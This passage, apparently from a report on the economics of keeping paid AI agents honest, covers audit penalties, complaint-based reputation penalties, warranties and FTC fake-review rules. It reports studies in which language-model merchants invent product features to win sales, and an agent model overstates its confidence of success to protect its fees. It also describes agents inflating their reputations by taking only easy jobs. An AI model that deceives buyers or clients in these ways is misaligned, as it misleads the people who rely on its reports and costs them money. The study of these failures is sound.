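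Real audits also miss some bad agents. If an audit catches a share *d* of the bad agents it examines and condemns a share *e* of the good ones, the smallest penalty that deters cheating is *G*/(*pd*). That penalty costs a good agent's operator *eG*/*d* on average. The table keeps *G* at 60 and *p* at 0.05, and its error rates are invented.

| Check | Bad agents caught | Good agents condemned | Penalty needed | Good operator's expected loss |
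| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-perfect audit | 100% | 1% | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| Expert review | 90% | 3% | 1,333 | 2 |
| Automated scan | 40% | 10% | 3,000 | 15 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2,400 | 60 |

A coin toss costs good and bad operators the same, so no penalty makes it useful.

Audit frequency does not affect the honest operator's expected loss, because more frequent audits allow a smaller penalty. Frequency does matter when the marketplace can collect only a limited amount. If an anonymous operator has deposited 300 and the marketplace cannot collect more than that, the audit probability *p* must be at least 0.2, which means four times as many audits.

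If audits deter all cheating, they find nothing, and a marketplace that wants to save money will be tempted to stop them. If it does, operators who notice will start cheating again. A marketplace can make the threat of audits more believable by publishing how many it carries out.

### Penalties based on complaints

Often a marketplace can't audit sellers' claims, because only the seller knows the truth about what it sells. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a market, in which the merchants are language models that write their own product listings. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's real features, and may add further features, true or invented. The platform sees only how many buyers complain, though some misled buyers never do and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

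Each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which recovers gradually and affects how much it sells. After each round, the platform lowers it by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the rate the platform forgives, *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty, and *λ* makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants. Yang and colleagues set *τ* at about 7.5 per cent, one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints. A platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group.

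They set *λ* at about 3.6, so a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a merchant with no reputation for the same excess of complaints. As in the audit condition, the penalty has to rise because buyers are assumed to scrutinise trusted merchants less, which lowers the chance of detection. The platform cannot measure this effect from complaints alone, so it has to guess its size. Likewise, the lighter supervision that *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes for trusted agents is safe only if those agents have more to lose.

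The simulations used real product data from 3,350 brands, with 30 merchants competing over five or six rounds. Merchants told to be honest still invented between 43 and 93 per cent of the features they added when under pressure to win sales, depending on the model and the wording of the instruction. The complaint-based penalty gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models tested. Under this penalty, honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty and 96 per cent under three established reputation methods.

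Small merchants might do worse in practice. If 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest merchant with 200 sales has about a 4 per cent chance of exceeding the forgiven rate. With 20 sales, the chance is 26 per cent, because two complaints are enough. A platform could wait for more sales before penalising anyone, but this would give new cheats more time.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales. On its own, it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest when, after each fall in reputation, the software also gave them a note that asked them to reconsider what might have caused it, without mentioning honesty. When merchants kept the lesson for later rounds, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones, relative to merchants that faced no penalty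 and received a generic note at the same times. Deterrence therefore depends on someone connecting the lost sales with the lie. An operator watching its revenue would probably make that connection, but an unattended agent may not.

Yang and colleagues also told the models to keep their lies just within the rate the scheme forgives. The models far exceeded that rate, inventing 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, and lost reputation. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at staying within it. If 30 per cent of misled buyers complain, a merchant that calculates perfectly could invent a tenth of its added features without penalty. The scheme has not run on a live marketplace, and the tests did not include colluding merchants. A merchant might also pay people to complain about a rival.

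### Agents that exaggerate their confidence

An agent with a public score can also tell a client how likely it is to succeed at a particular job. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies whether concern for their reputation keeps agents honest about these estimates.

In their game, a client can do a task herself or pay an agent a smaller amount to try it. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. The client doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or cares only about fees. She has to hire it to find out whether it would succeed. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, doing the task herself costs 40, and the agent charges 10. She should hire the agent if its chance of success is above 70 per cent.

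Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game, given a mild restriction on how the last period is played. If clients believed that every agent reported honestly, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck. An agent that cares only about fees could then claim confidence on hard tasks without risking its reputation.

How much such an agent bluffs depends on its reputation. In the main case, where clients hire only after a confident report, an agent that would still get its next job after a failure claims high confidence on every task. An agent that would lose its next job after one failure does the same if it values the current fee highly enough. Otherwise, it bluffs on some hard tasks, and on more of them when clients trust it more.

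Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success for each task. Across 100 combinations of client beliefs and weight on the present fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks. It bluffed only 72 per cent of the time in cases where theory predicts it always would, partly because it underestimated how readily clients would hire it.

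In another test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, it got 73 per cent of them right and gave an average confidence of 82 per cent. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. When it claimed at least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time under direct questioning but only 74 per cent of the time in the game.

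They calculate that this behaviour would make a client who takes reports at face value lose 68 per cent of what she would gain from an honest agent. A client who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could avoid only 29 per cent of that loss. She couldn't avoid the rest because bluffing removes information from the reports. The calculation uses mathematical models of clients, so the figures don't show how people would respond.

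### What each design makes expensive

The agent in the Confidence Game keeps its fee even if it fails, so only reputation restrains it. A warranty adds a financial penalty for failure. Suppose an agent charges 10, succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and must pay the client 12.5 if it fails. On a hard task the expected payment is 10, which equals the fee. On an easy task it is 1.25, so the operator still keeps 8.75 on average. Offering the warranty then shows that the agent expects to succeed. *MarketBench* found that agents are poor at predicting their own success, but the warranty still compensates the client for an honest mistake.

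A client could also collect the payment by inventing a failure, so someone independent has to judge claims. Most designs for keeping agents honest depend on such a judge or on some other party behaving well.

| Design | What it makes expensive | What it depends on | How far it has got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | Accepting jobs the agent will probably fail | Failures that clients can prove | Long used for ordinary goods, little evidence for agents |
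| Escrow | Taking payment without delivering | Someone to settle disputes | In use by a marketplace on Base |
| Complaint-based penalty | Misleading many buyers | Buyers who notice and complain | Simulated |
| Graded verification (*AgentReputation*) | Building a strong record with poor work | Reviewers whom operators cannot influence | Proposed, not built |
| Exposure limits (AgentValve) | Getting large payments without first earning trust | Honest parties at the start of the network | Prototype on a test blockchain |
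| Independent re-execution | Reporting a false result | Jobs that someone else can repeat | Part of ERC-8004, but Xiong and colleagues found no working registry |

Escrow prevents an operator from disappearing with a client's payment, but it doesn't help if the client discovers a flaw after releasing the money. It also does little against false ratings, since an operator can still hire its own agent and rate it highly.

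*AgentReputation* would make a good record harder to fake by giving more weight to stricter checks. It ranks automated tests above code scans, and reviews by experts who try to find faults above both. Agent α, with no expert-checked security work, might have to post a larger deposit than β or lose the job. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure a check's strength. One candidate is *e*/*d*, the ratio of good agents condemned to bad agents caught, because it determines how much deterrence costs honest operators.

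A score can be misleading even after strict checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Every entry in its record would still pass an audit. *AgentReputation*'s separate records for debugging and security work would help a little, but a marketplace would also have to record how hard each job was.

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, reduces what a cheat can gain instead of raising the penalty. Each payment lowers the limits on the trust links it relies on. If the client is satisfied, the system restores those limits and strengthens the client's own link to the provider. Otherwise, the reduction is permanent. In the earlier example, the links to a dishonest group had a total limit of 20, so if the group cheats a client out of 6, it can take at most 14 more.

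A new provider can buy its first link for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit, so it must pay 5 to be able to steal 5. A patient provider can still raise its limit through honest work and cheat later, so AgentValve caps losses but does not identify which agents are good. The network also has to start with parties that Zhang and colleagues assume are honest.

A prototype ran on a local test blockchain, using a network derived from eight months of Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit even when the attacker had 10,000 false identities. It cost between 4 and 21 cents to admit a common payment, which is cheap for a security audit but expensive for the median paid agent on Base, which had earned 70 cents in total.

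Independent re-execution, in which another party runs the job again and compares the results, suits calculations and code. It is less suited to written work, because a language model may produce a different but equally good answer the second time. It is unsafe for jobs that send emails or move money.

### The law on fake ratings

Operators who fake ratings may also face legal penalties. A consumer-protection rule from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also forbids them to buy reviews they should have known were fake, or to pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The refunded five-star reviews on Amazon would break the rule, but Taobao's rebate for any review, good or bad, would not.

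The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If a fake review earned a seller $60, that penalty would deter it as long as the seller had to pay for at least one in about 885 fakes. DLA Piper (2025) counted only one case under the FTC's fake review rule by late December 2025, against Growth Cave, along with ten warning letters.

National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two more cases from spring 2026. One was against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for making children taller, and the other was against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posted five-star reviews for repair businesses that did not exist. In November, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations without admitting liability. D'Innocenzio's *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*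 (2026) reports that the allegations concerned reviews, shipping times and the origin of cotton, so the sum was not for false reviews alone.

The TruHeight case also shows how a seller's ability to pay limits a penalty. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, it suspends the rest because they cannot afford more. A $750,000 penalty would have to be more than five times as likely as a $4 million one to deter as well.

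The FTC rule probably covers an operator that writes fake human reviews of its agent, since it applies to anyone who sells products or services and counts a numerical score alone as a review. Its coverage of ratings by software is less clear, because it applies to evaluations by a consumer or "purported consumer" and does not define "consumer". According to FTC staff, AI-generated stock avatars would not be giving consumer reviews, and most endorsements by businesses fall outside the rule. An honest rating that one company's software gives another company's agent is therefore probably outside it too. But the rule may cover an operator that passes off 100 of its own wallets as independent customers, because those could be "purported consumers". No court appears to have decided this, and the general ban on deceptive practices might apply even if the rule does not.

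Arena votes and benchmark results don't fit the FTC rule's definition of a consumer review well. One provision that could matter for rankings bars a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. A registry that only hosts and averages ratings is not liable for fake ones. Clients cannot sue under the rule, and the FTC would struggle to penalise an operator known only by its wallet address.

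Companies that supply tools for faking reviews may now face less risk of enforcement. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews, but it later set that order aside. Mondaq reports that the agency found the original complaint legally insufficient and the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

### Rich operators, captured auditors and expensive checks

Deposits favour operators who can raise money cheaply. If tying up a deposit of 1,200 costs one operator 2 per cent and another 10 per cent, the first pays 24 and the second 120. If a good score is worth 60, the second operator would lose money by taking part, however good its agent is. Auditing four times as often would allow a deposit of 300, which would cost them 6 and 30, so both could take part. A marketplace could also build up the deposit by holding back part of an operator's earnings. *AgentReputation*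 suggests that newcomers could instead start with demonstration tasks or restricted jobs, but notes that nobody has tested which approach works best.

Large penalties give operators more reason to bribe auditors. An operator about to lose 1,200 would pay an auditor almost that much to overlook a false score. Suppose a second auditor rechecks one audit in ten and always exposes a bribe. The first auditor then needs to stand to lose at least 12,000 if exposed in order to refuse. If the operator's penalty is only 300, 3,000 is enough. *AgentReputation* recommends assigning reviewers at random and having others check their verdicts independently.

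An auditor that receives a share of the penalties has an incentive to condemn good agents. A fixed fee removes that incentive but rewards quick, careless work. The marketplace could mix jobs with known faults into the sample and see whether the auditor finds them.

Checking a job can also cost more than the job itself. Suppose a job sells for 5 and an expert review costs 40. Reviewing one job in 100 adds only 0.40 per job. If skipping the work saves the operator 4 per job, the penalty has to be 400 to cancel that gain.

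A deposit of 400 deters an operator from cheating on one job, but not on many at once. An operator that skips the work on 100 jobs before any review saves 400. Reviews have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, so the operator expects to lose only 254 of its deposit. The marketplace can fix this by holding the payments for the whole batch in escrow until the reviews are finished. An operator that is caught would then also lose 500 in fees, which raises its expected loss to 571.

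Audits and penalties work for agents that do many similar jobs, but not for a single job that costs more to check than it is worth, especially if the operator has posted no deposit and doesn't expect more work. A buyer with such a job can rely on the agent's record only if someone has checked similar work and the operator still has a reason to protect that record.
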